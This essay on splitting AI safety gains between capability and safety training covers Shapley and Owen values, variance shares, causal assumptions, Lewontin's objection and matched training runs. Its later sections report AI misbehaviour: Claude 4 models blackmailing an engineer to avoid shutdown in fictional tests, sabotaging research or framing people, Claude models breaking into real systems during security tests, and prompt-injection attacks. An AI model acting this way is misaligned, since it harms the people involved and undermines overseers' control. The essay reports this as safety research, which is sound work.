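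(4 × 20 + 2 × 5) / 6 = 15 points

Each method gets 10 points, so the recipe's total falls from 22.5 to 20. If the developer divided the recipe into nine methods that had no effect unless all nine were present, capability's share would rise to 18.5.

Redundant causes have the opposite effect. If either of the two methods were enough to produce the recipe's full effect, capability would add 20 points only when it came first, and its share would fall to 10. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make this objection more generally in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They show that listing an exact copy of one input to a prediction model changes the shares of all the inputs, although its predictions stay the same.

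The Owen value deals with this by grouping related causes. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group come one after another, so capability can't come between the two safety methods. That leaves four of the six orders. Capability comes before both methods in two of them, where it adds 20 points, and after both in the other two, where it adds 5. Its share is again the average of the two, 12.5 points, and the recipe's 22.5 points are split evenly between the methods. Dividing the recipe into more parts no longer changes capability's share.

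With the Owen value, the total for safety training doesn't depend on how someone subdivides it, so this is a good solution if everyone agrees on the groups. For AI releases, they may not. OpenAI's reinforcement learning improves both capability and safety, so it could go in either group, and moving it from one to the other would change the result.

### Shapley shares of explained variance

Statisticians use the same averaging to divide a regression's R² among its predictors. In this method, called LMG after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, the players are the predictors and v(S) is the R² of a regression on the predictors in S. The method divides up all the explained variance, including the part the predictors share. Kumar and colleagues trace this use of Shapley averaging to papers by Kruskal and by Lipovetsky and Conklin.

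When two predictors are equally correlated with the safety score, as in the earlier example, the symmetry axiom alone guarantees them equal shares. LMG can also give credit to a predictor that has no effect. Suppose that safety depends only on capability, with a correlation of 0.8, and that safety training has no effect on safety but has a correlation of 0.9 with capability. Training then has a correlation of 0.72 with the safety score. R² is 0.64 for capability alone, 0.52 for training alone and 0.64 for both. LMG gives capability 0.38 and training 0.26, so training gets about 40% of the credit despite having no effect.

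The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to what a predictor adds to R², not to its effect on an AI model. Training raises R² when it enters the regression first, because it is a proxy for capability.

LMG shares also depend on which models are in the study. With one of each of the four invented models, capability gets 24% of the explained variance. In the larger collection described earlier, where capability and the recipe usually improve together, it gets 44%. Its share of the actual gain is 36% in both cases. The share is 24% rather than 36% with equal numbers of each model because variance depends on the squares of the effects, and the squares of 12.5 and 22.5 are in a ratio of about 24 to 76.

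### Progress in image and language models

The best-known uses of Shapley values for a question like this one concern progress in AI capability. Developers have used more computing power and data over the years while also improving their algorithms, and researchers want to know how much of the progress came from each. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied models that classify photographs. They fitted a formula to published results in which accuracy depends on the computing power and data used in training and on the year of publication:

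accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C rises with the year and the logarithm of computing power, D rises with the year and the logarithm of the amount of data, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The year represents better algorithms. The formula can predict the accuracy of any combination, including ones that nobody has trained. With the published estimates and the same amount of data as AlexNet, an influential model from 2012, it predicts these accuracies (in per cent):

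| | AlexNet's computing power | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| **2012 algorithms** | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| **2016 algorithms** | 71.1 | 75.1 |

Averaging the two orders gives algorithms 9.5 of the 14.4 points and computing power 4.9. Erdil and Besiroglu did this calculation for pairs of real models, with data as a third cause, which makes six orders to average. Depending on the pair, algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement and computing power for roughly 30% to 55%. When they repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy, no share moved by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

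*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) applied the same method to about 230 language models. It attributed 60–95% of the improvement between pairs of models to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, for example, 81% of the improvement came from scale and 19% from algorithms.

Algorithms account for a larger share in the same study when progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms since 2014 have been worth as much as using 22,000 times more computing power, while actual computing power grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 42% of the total. This differs from 19% partly because of the scale and partly because the two calculations cover different periods and models, but the difference is a good reason to say what each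 figure is a percentage of when quoting it.

In both studies, the Shapley calculation is exact but its inputs are predictions, and averaging over orders doesn't reduce their uncertainty. No one trained a 2012 network with GPT-3's computing power, for example. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and larger models tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their two estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, one for the efficient use of model size and one for the efficient use of data, are each consistent with zero, although the combined estimate isn't. They say the Shapley analysis "weakly supports" the view that scale has mattered more than algorithms.

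### When better algorithms need more computing power

Using a formula also requires an assumption about how the causes interact. In the main version used by Ho and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress saves the same proportion of computing power for small models as for large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

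The benefit of the newer design therefore grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the computing power typical of 2023 and estimated that all the algorithmic advances they considered had together cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale, accounted for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. These figures are uncertain because the biggest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two designs' growth rates were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

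The experiments still cast doubt on the idea that algorithms and computing power make separate contributions. Ho and colleagues had tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted published results about as well as their main one, so the published results alone couldn't show which kind of formula was right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. If a developer in that case needs both to make any progress, whichever is added second gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so each gets half, however much work went into either.

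The experiments also show why combining the results of separate ablations can mislead. An ablation removes one component from the finished system, so it measures what that component contributes when it is added last. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components of a small Transformer with older versions, one at a time. Multiplying the individual effects suggested that the four together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once showed a factor of 1.33, or 2.7 by another reading of the training curves. They attribute the gap to modern components depending on one another, much as a modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than a Model T.

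The ablation results can also add up to less than the actual gain. The invented developer's ablations give 5 points for capability and 15 for the recipe, a total of 20, but the actual gain is 35. In this case the two causes can partly replace each other, so removing only one reduces the gain by relatively little.

The choice of starting point affects the whole calculation. For one series of modern Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency grew by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a simpler Transformer. Similarly, the safety gain over a model with almost no safety training may differ greatly from the gain over last year's release.

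### Criticisms of Shapley shares

*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, the 2026 study of reference groups, objects that averaging hides differences a researcher may care about. Suppose a second developer's capability improvement adds 12.5 points under either recipe, and its new recipe adds 22.5 points at either capability level. Its Shapley shares match the first developer's, although its causes don't interact. The only remedy is to publish the results for each order as well as the average, which is easy with two causes but unmanageable with ten.

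Averaging can also cancel an effect completely. Suppose that greater capability raises the score from 60 to 70 under the old recipe but lowers it from 90 to 80 under the new one. Capability's Shapley share is then (10 − 10) / 2, or zero, although it changes the score by 10 points under both recipes. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that when researchers use Shapley values to explain a single prediction by a machine-learning model, an input that matters to the prediction can likewise get a share of zero.

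That paper also shows that an input that doesn't matter can get a share above zero. This is less of a problem for safety gains if the developer has trained every combination of changes. When researchers explain a prediction, they often score a group of inputs by averaging the model's output over possible values of the other inputs, so an input can get credit for its effect in cases other than the one they are explaining. The developer's table contains measured scores for the actual combinations, so a change that affects none of those scores gets a share of zero.

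*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that misleading shares arise because the calculation includes combinations it should exclude. Some combinations of capability and safety training may be just as hard to justify. A method that teaches a model to reason about written rules may be meaningless for a model that can't reason, yet the Shapley value gives that pairing the same weight as any other. One alternative is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which exclude any order that puts an effect before its cause. If capability had to come first, it would get 20 points and the recipe 15. Kumar and colleagues, who discuss this version, consider it a serious limitation that the result depends so much on what the researcher already believes about the causes.

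The axioms are also open to question. Kumar and colleagues point out that game theorists find linearity less obviously fair than the others and adopt it partly for mathematical convenience. Dropping it would allow other rules, including one that gives nothing to causes that never matter and divides the gain equally among the rest. Capability and the recipe would then get 17.5 points each. Few people would prefer that rule, since it ignores how much each cause contributes, but it shows that the figure of 12.5 depends on the choice of axioms as well as on the four scores.

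In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021) divide credit between a learning algorithm and its training data, which is close to the developer's problem. They noticed that if an existing algorithm and a new one are both players, someone who submits an exact copy of the existing algorithm gets as much credit as its inventor. They therefore treat the existing algorithm as a baseline, so a copy gets no credit. The calculation for the four invented models likewise counts only points gained over the old release.

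In this method, an algorithm's value is its average advantage over the baseline across training sets of different sizes, from empty to complete. In one experiment, three versions of a simple classifier were equally accurate when trained on all 300 examples, but the version that learned best from small samples got the most credit. This makes sense for judging how useful an algorithm is in general, but someone who already has all 300 examples would have no reason to prefer that version.

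The same limitation applies to a developer considering cuts to its safety programme. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor guide to action because they average the effect of any particular change with other quantities. The new recipe's share is 22.5 points, but going back to the old recipe would lower the new release's score by 15 points, from 95 to 80. The share is larger because it averages those 15 points with the 30 points the recipe adds to the weaker model, which the developer has already replaced.

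## What a decomposition must assume to be causal

Dividing the invented developer's 35-point gain takes four scores, and an outsider has only two. S(c,t) is the score a model would get with capability c and safety recipe t, where 0 stands for the old version of each and 1 for the new. The old release gives S(0,0) = 60 and the new release gives S(1,1) = 95. The outsider has no model with only the greater capability, which would give S(1,0), or with only the new recipe, which would give S(0,1).

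Any claim about how many points capability caused is also a claim about at least one model missing from the data. The same problem arises in other fields. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) divides a change in a single case between a new input and a new mechanism. Its formula combines two observed results with two counterfactual ones, which are what would have happened if only the input or only the mechanism had changed. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) considers larger problems, such as why a manufacturer's sales rose from one year to the next. However many causes are listed, the data contain only two combinations, one with every cause as it was in the first year and one with every cause as it was in the second. With capability and ten safety methods as the causes, two releases would provide data on only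 two of 2,048 combinations.

The notation also assumes that a score depends only on c and t. If the developer revised its test between the releases, part of the 35-point gain may come from that revision instead.

### How far the known scores narrow the answer

Capability's Shapley share is the average of its effects under the two recipes:

½ × [S(1,0) − S(0,0) + S(1,1) − S(0,1)] = ½ × [35 + S(1,0) − S(0,1)]

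If neither change ever lowers the score, each missing model must score between 60 and 95. Capability's share is 0% if S(1,0) is 60 and S(0,1) is 95, and 100% if those scores are swapped. The published scores are therefore consistent with any share.

Now suppose the developer trains the stronger model with the old recipe and it scores 80. Capability's share becomes ½ × [115 − S(0,1)], which lies between 10 and 27.5 points, or 29% and 79% of the gain. The range shrinks or grows with what the researcher is willing to assume:

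| Known scores | Assumption | Capability's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 95 | Scores lie between 0 and 100 | −93% to 193% |
| 60 and 95 | Neither change lowers the score | 0% to 100% |
| 60, 95 and S(1,0) = 80 | Scores lie between 0 and 100 | 21% to 164% |
| 60, 95 and S(1,0) = 80 | Neither change lowers the score | 29% to 79% |
| 60, 95 and S(1,0) = 80 | As above, and each change adds no more when the other is already present | 29% to 57% |
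| All four | None | 36% |

Assuming that capability never lowers a safety score is risky, because a stronger agent can also complete more of the harmful tasks. The assumption in the fifth row is reasonable if the two changes prevent some of the same failures, but wrong for a safety method that works only in strong models.

Economists use similar assumptions to estimate limits on how much schooling raises wages. They may assume that more schooling never lowers a person's wage and that each extra year adds no more than the one before. They may also assume that people who choose more schooling would earn at least as much on average as others if both had the same schooling. *Concave monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection* (2014) combined all three assumptions, using data from a long-running American survey. Its upper limits were substantially lower than those from using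 fewer of these assumptions, but the narrower range is an improvement only if the added assumptions are true.

The developer can measure how much the new recipe adds to the stronger model without any of these assumptions by training one extra model, the stronger one with the old recipe. The difference is S(1,1) − S(1,0) = 95 − 80 = 15 points, which is also how much safety the developer would lose by going back to the old recipe. This figure doesn't depend on the fourth score, the weaker model's score with the new recipe, which matters only for dividing the credit for the whole gain. It is often better to ask the narrower question, because the data may be enough to answer it even when they can't settle the full division.

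### Hidden common causes

An outsider can't train the stronger model with the old recipe, so the obvious substitute is another developer's model with the same capability and a recipe similar to the old one. If that model scores 86, capability seems to add 26 points under the old recipe, and the new recipe seems to add only 9 points to the new model.

But suppose the second developer is richer. It spent some of its money on computing power, which made the model more capable, and some on checking its training data for errors, which added 6 points to the safety score. Without the data checks, the model would have scored 80, and the two effects would have been 20 and 15 points. Money is a hidden common cause here because it raises capability and also raises safety through data checks that the outsider hasn't measured.

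Quintas-Martinez and colleagues have to assume that no unrecorded factor differs between the two samples and affects both the outcome and one of the listed causes. Adding more models from equally rich developers wouldn't remove the bias, since those models would probably benefit from the same data checks. The outsider would need to measure the checks or find strong models whose developers had skipped them. A developer that trains the missing models itself can avoid the problem by keeping everything else the same.

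### Too little overlap

Even without a hidden common cause, the data must include models in which capability and the recipe vary separately. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine two ways of estimating missing results. One is to learn how the outcome depends on the other variables in the first sample and apply that relationship to the second sample's values. The other is to average the outcomes in the first sample, giving more weight to cases that resemble those in the second. The combined estimate is still right if either the relationship or the weights are wrong, but not if both are.

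Both approaches fail when the second sample contains kinds of cases that the first lacks, a problem known as lack of overlap. A manufacturer may have thousands of sales records for each year, and many of this year's probably resemble some of last year's, but two AI releases provide only one model each. Developers often drop an old recipe before they build much stronger models, so there may be no model with the old recipe that is close to the new release in capability.

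A researcher can still extrapolate, but the result then depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the old release scores 50 on capability and 60 on safety, an earlier model with the same recipe scores 40 and 50, and the new release scores 70 and 95. A straight line through the two older models predicts that the old recipe would score 80 on safety at the new release's capability. Another curve assumes that the failure rate falls by one fifth for every 10 points of capability, as it did between the older models, from 50% to 40%. It would then be 25.6% at the new release's capability, for a safety score of 74.4. Both curves fit the older models exactly, but the new recipe adds 15 points according to the first and 20.6 according to the second.

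Smaller models trained with a new recipe can provide some evidence of what that recipe does at lower capability. OpenAI's Luna, for example, had the same types of data and training as the more capable Astra. Luna's scores don't show what Astra would have done with the older training.

### Changing one cause while holding the other fixed

S(1,0) has a definite value only if changing capability while keeping the recipe fixed has a clear meaning. Data filtering can make this unclear. Suppose the new recipe includes removing documents about dangerous pathogens from the pretraining data. The model can no longer answer some harmful questions, so its safety score rises. It may also do worse on ordinary questions about biology and medicine, which would lower its capability score. The filter is intended to improve safety, but it does so by making the model less capable in one area.

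If c means the capability score, the developer can't apply the filter and hold c fixed without also changing something else. It could make up the lost points by training the model on more mathematics, but the model would then have the same score with a different mix of abilities. If c instead means the resources that go into a model, such as its size, the computing power used to train it and the rest of its data, the developer can hold c fixed and train the model with and without the filter. Everything the filter does then counts as an effect of the recipe, including whatever it achieves by removing knowledge. This second definition usually suits a developer better because the developer can control these resources.

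Keeping the recipe fixed can be just as hard to define. Suppose the developer has each model criticise its own answers and then trains it on the improved versions. A stronger model will probably write better criticism, so it will learn from better examples even though the procedure hasn't changed. The developer could instead give both models the same examples, but that might change S(1,0). The developer needs to decide which comparison it wants before it trains the model.

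### Effects that run through capability

The four-model example assumes that changing the recipe doesn't affect capability. Without that assumption, the recipe's effect on safety can have two correct values. Suppose the old release has a capability score of 50 and the new one 70, and under the old recipe each extra point of capability adds one point to the safety score. Suppose also that the new recipe lowers the stronger model's capability score by 4 points, perhaps because it makes the model refuse some legitimate tasks.

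With the old recipe, the stronger model would have scored 74 on capability and 84 on safety, so the new recipe adds 11 points of safety in total. An old-recipe model with the same capability score as the new model, 70, would score 80 on safety, so the new recipe adds 15 points at equal capability. The other −4 points come from the drop in capability from 74 to 70. In statistics, the 15 points are a direct effect, the −4 points are an indirect effect, and capability is the mediator.

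The indirect effect can also be positive. If the new recipe raised capability by 4 points, perhaps by teaching the model to follow instructions more closely, the stronger model would have scored 66 on capability and 76 on safety with the old recipe. The total effect would then be 19 points instead of 11, and the direct effect would still be 15.

The total effect is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to drop the recipe, because dropping it would also reverse its effect on capability. The direct effect is more useful for testing whether the recipe makes a model safer than others of the same capability.

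Quintas-Martinez and colleagues count all of a cause's effects, including those it has through other causes. To calculate these, they need to know an order in which no later cause affects an earlier one. That might be realistic for a developer that finishes pretraining before it begins any safety work. It is harder to defend for a model like Astra, where safety work ran throughout training, because capability and safety training may each have affected the other at different stages. A researcher would then have to treat each stage as a separate cause, which requires more missing models.

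### Lewontin's objection

These conditions determine whether researchers can work out the missing scores, but even with all four scores, dividing the gain between safety training and general capability may not make sense. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made this argument about heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that environmental differences couldn't explain the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, discuss the paper as part of Lewontin's long opposition to biological determinism.

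Analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the variation in an outcome into parts associated with each factor and with their interaction. Lewontin argued that we can't use it to measure how much each cause contributed to a single result when the causes interact, because their contributions aren't separate. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall is a senseless way to divide the credit.

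Researchers had tried to avoid this difficulty by explaining differences between individuals instead of the trait itself. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer applies only to the population they studied. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment changes. He pointed out that inherited disorders of metabolism would otherwise be incurable.

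He thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait for every combination of genes and environment. When the survival rates of fruit-fly larvae from different genetic lines were plotted at three temperatures, the curves often crossed, so the line that survived best at one temperature could do worse than others at another. The four scores S(c,t) are a small norm of reaction for AI models. Crossing curves would mean a recipe made weaker models safer and stronger ones less safe.

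Variance shares can even give the wrong prediction for how the variance would change if a source of variation disappeared. With one of each of the four invented models, the variance of the safety scores is about 180, and capability uniquely explains 22% of it. If all the models had the new capability, the scores would be 80 and 95, and the variance would fall by 69% rather than 22%. If they all had the old capability, the scores would be 60 and 90, and the variance would rise by 25%. Lewontin gives a similar example with genes and environments.

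He allows one exception, when the effects add, meaning that each cause makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. The mix of individuals then no longer matters for estimating the effects. The invented scores are additive on a logarithmic scale but not in points.

Lewontin also warns against assuming that effects add just because the analysis finds little interaction. In the earlier collection of 20 invented models, the interaction is still −15 points, but it explains only about 2% of the variance because most of the models have both changes or neither. When so few models have only one of the two changes, a large interaction is easy to miss.

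### Replies to Lewontin

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) discusses a case in which dividing an effect does make sense. He asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physics has a law for calculating each force from the particle's surroundings. If the forces act in the same direction and gravity supplies three of the four units of force, it is reasonable to credit gravity with three quarters of the acceleration.

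No comparable laws exist for capability and safety training. A safety recipe produces no points without a model to train, so researchers can measure its effect only by comparing complete models.

Robert Northcott, another philosopher, shares Lewontin's doubts about variance but thinks we can still measure the strength of a cause. He argued in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) that ANOVA is badly suited to this and that a better definition exists. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives that definition as a difference between two outcomes:

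strength = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the outcome, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative level for comparison, and W is the set of background conditions that stay the same. The strength of a cause therefore depends on both the alternative and the background.

Northcott illustrates this with invented plants that differ in breed and fertiliser. ANOVA attributes 36 times as much variation to fertiliser as to breed. But suppose a farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which would raise the average height by 3 units, or the best breed for every plant, which would raise it by 5. The farmer should choose the breed, even though fertiliser explains more of the variation.

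Northcott also holds that one can sometimes divide responsibility for an individual result, as long as the comparison is clear. For the new release, the strengths of the two causes are the ablation results given earlier, 15 points for the recipe and 5 for the extra capability. They don't add up to the whole gain, but Northcott doesn't require them to. He notes that measuring a cause's strength often takes only two cells of a table, whereas ANOVA needs the whole table. This is a good argument for first training whichever missing model bears on a decision.

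Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, use causal diagrams and equations to examine when a variance share has a causal meaning. They show that if genes and environment act additively and independently, heritability is the proportion by which variation would fall if everyone had the same genes. In one example with two plant breeds, variation would fall by 60% whichever breed remained. In another example, where genes and environment interact, heritability is about 50%, but variation would fall by 34% or 66%, depending on which breed remained. The heritability figure is the average of these two reductions.

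Causes that vary together raise a further problem. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, would solve it by tracing the shared variation to its origin. In their example, an imaginary country refuses to send red-haired children to school, so genes for red hair lead to lower reading scores. They would count the resulting variation in scores as genetic because the chain of causes starts with the children's genes.

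By the same rule, if a developer gives its models more safety training because they are more capable, the shared variation would count towards capability. This rule consistently describes where the variation began, but it is a poor guide to what to change. The country could raise reading scores by sending every child to school, and the developer could lose much of its safety gain by stopping the extra training.

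Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, also criticizes Lewontin's own examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors, which obscures how hard it is to get from effects to factors. For example, a developer who knows that a recipe adds 15 points must still find out which of the recipe's methods are responsible.

### Uses that need fewer assumptions

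Lewontin wanted geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities", but he accepted some uses of variance. Separating the additive part of genetic variation from the rest can help predict how quickly selection will change a population.

Prediction can work for AI releases too, as long as developers behave as they did before. In the earlier example where safety training usually rises with capability, a regression on capability alone correctly predicts an 18-point gain for a release with 10 more points of capability. If the developer adds no training, the gain will be only 10 points.

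Variance shares are also still useful for describing published models. A researcher might find, for instance, that capability distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones less well than it did two years ago. New safety methods, different tests or a different mix of developers could explain this change, so finding it is a reason to investigate the causes.

Anyone who reports causal shares should state the assumptions behind them. Suppose the hypothetical developer has trained the stronger model with the old recipe, but hasn't trained the weaker model with the new one. It can report that the new recipe adds 15 points to the stronger model. If it assumes that neither change lowers the score, it can also report that capability's share of the whole gain is between 29% and 79%. If it assumes that the two effects add, it gets a single figure of 57%, which implies that the weaker model would score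 75 with the new recipe. That model would actually score 90, which makes capability's share 36%.

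## Training the same model with and without a safety method

If the invented developer trains its stronger model again with the old recipe, it can learn that the new recipe adds 15 points. Most real experiments of this kind test a single safety method instead of a whole recipe. Researchers start two training runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and use the method in only one. They then run the same tests on both finished models. Pretraining and model size can't explain a difference in the results, because the models share both.

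Anthropic reported such a comparison in September 2026, after several Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It wanted to know why Claude Mythos 5 had so readily dismissed evidence that its targets were real, a tendency it calls biased reasoning. Anthropic trained a second version from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using more alignment environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. In some, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. A grading model then scored both versions and the checkpoint for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment environments.

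The second version improved on the checkpoint by 2.4 points with the added environments. Mythos 5 improved by 1.1 points without them, presumably because of the rest of its training, so 1.3 points is a fairer estimate of the environments' effect than 2.4. This estimate assumes that the two versions trained for equally long.

### What the two runs must have in common

Both runs should use the same computing power, the same number of examples and the same general training data. If a method adds 10,000 safety examples and the control run gets nothing in their place, the control gets less training. The result mixes the effect of the safety examples with that of further training of any kind, which can be large. In the fine-tuning study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, training on harmless science questions alone changed the measured rate of harmful replies by more than 20 points in two models.

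The control model should therefore receive 10,000 other examples of similar length and format. No substitute is completely neutral, since extra mathematics problems might improve a model's reasoning and extra conversations might make it more eager to please. The experiment measures the effect of the safety examples compared with whatever replaced them, so the best substitute is usually the material the developer would train on if it dropped the method.

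Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a weaker baseline, the model before any further training. They had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test ways to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score it closed:

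share closed = (new score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 60 and the trained model scores 90, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100. For all ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the baseline on a test that the agents had never seen. Comparing against the baseline is a sensible way to search for methods that work, but each method's score includes any improvement that 30 minutes of ordinary training would have produced.

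The test conditions must also match. A written policy alone made GPT-5.6 Sol much more careful in OpenAI's office test, so a difference in system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) could easily outweigh the effect of a safety method. Many products also have filters that block dangerous requests or replies. A developer that wants to measure the model should switch them off for both versions, because filters that catch nearly everything will make both look safe whether or not the method works.

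Developers can easily change something besides the safety method between the two versions, by accident or for convenience. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early alignment environments and another without them. The second version also had a new penalty for asking users unnecessary questions, which could itself make a model less cautious. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

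### Which training data stopped the blackmail

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would stop this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this fine-tuning, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

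Their first dataset, about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with added instructions, such as to act transparently and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

The first dataset works as a substitute-data control for the second. Both show good behaviour in the same kind of dilemma, and the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to exactly 8,000 examples. The further drop of 12 points must therefore come from what the answers contain, since neither extra training nor practice with such dilemmas can explain it. Kutasov and colleagues think the explanations of why an action is right caused it.

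Another of their experiments had a weaker control. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehaviour, but the baseline skipped this stage, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training itself rather than the stories' content.

Even a well-matched experiment can mislead if the training resembles the test too closely. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when their agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but only 2.0% on a second test of the same weakness and −11.9% on a third, where the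 trained model did worse than the untrained one.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training data that was less like the tests. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well on the three tests as about 85 million tokens of the artificial dilemmas, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

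### A controlled pair beside two released models

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, lets readers compare a controlled experiment directly with the kind of evidence outsiders usually have. OpenAI trained its older models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The study describes training that judges the model's answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to give general information or suggest a safer alternative.

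In the controlled experiment, the researchers trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The two had the same architecture, pretraining data, general post-training and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The researchers also compared two released models: o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained to give safe completions. These models also differ in design, data and general capability.

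All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each, and a reasoning model graded the answers. Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. A separate test used 620 prompts on biological risks. In the table, dual-use prompts are those that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

| Measure | Controlled pair: refusals to safe completions | Released pair: o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
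|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Better | 9 points better |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | 10 points better |
| Safety on biology prompts | About the same | Much better |
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe | 87% to 90% | 85% to 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found each model more helpful | 30% and 53% | 32% and 56% |

Helpfulness rose by about the same amount in both pairs, which is good evidence that safe-completion training caused most of that gain in GPT-5 Thinking. On malicious prompts and biology, the new training made little difference to safety in the controlled pair, but GPT-5 Thinking did much better than o3. Its greater capability or some other change in training may be responsible. Yuan and colleagues think that stronger models may also learn safe completions more effectively, which would be an interaction between capability and the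 method.

Human reviewers saw a 3-point improvement in the controlled pair and a 5-point improvement in the released pair. Safe completions therefore account for 60% of the gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking only if the method works equally well in a larger model. The study also can't show how much either type of safety training achieves compared with none, because both models in the controlled pair had extensive safety training.

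The grading model's helpfulness scores also need careful interpretation. On its four-point scale, a bare refusal gets 1, and a response that adds safety advice gets 2 even if it doesn't help with the task. Safe-completion training teaches models to add such advice, so it is not surprising that the largest gain in the controlled pair, more than one point, was on malicious prompts.

### Testing several methods at once

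A safety recipe usually contains many methods. Developers can test each one by adding it to a baseline or by removing it from the full recipe, but these experiments can give opposite answers. Suppose the invented developer's new recipe consists of methods A and B, and either is enough to produce the full effect on the stronger model:

| Methods | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80 |
| A only | 95 |
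| B only | 95 |
| Both | 95 |

Suppose that adding either method A or method B to the baseline raises the score by 15 points, but removing either one from the full recipe, which includes both, doesn't change the score. A developer that tested only removal might decide that both methods were useless, drop both and lose 15 points. A developer that tested only addition would expect the pair to add 30 points and get 15. If the methods instead worked only in combination and together added 15 points, adding either one alone would have no effect, and removing either one from the full recipe would lower the score by 15 points.

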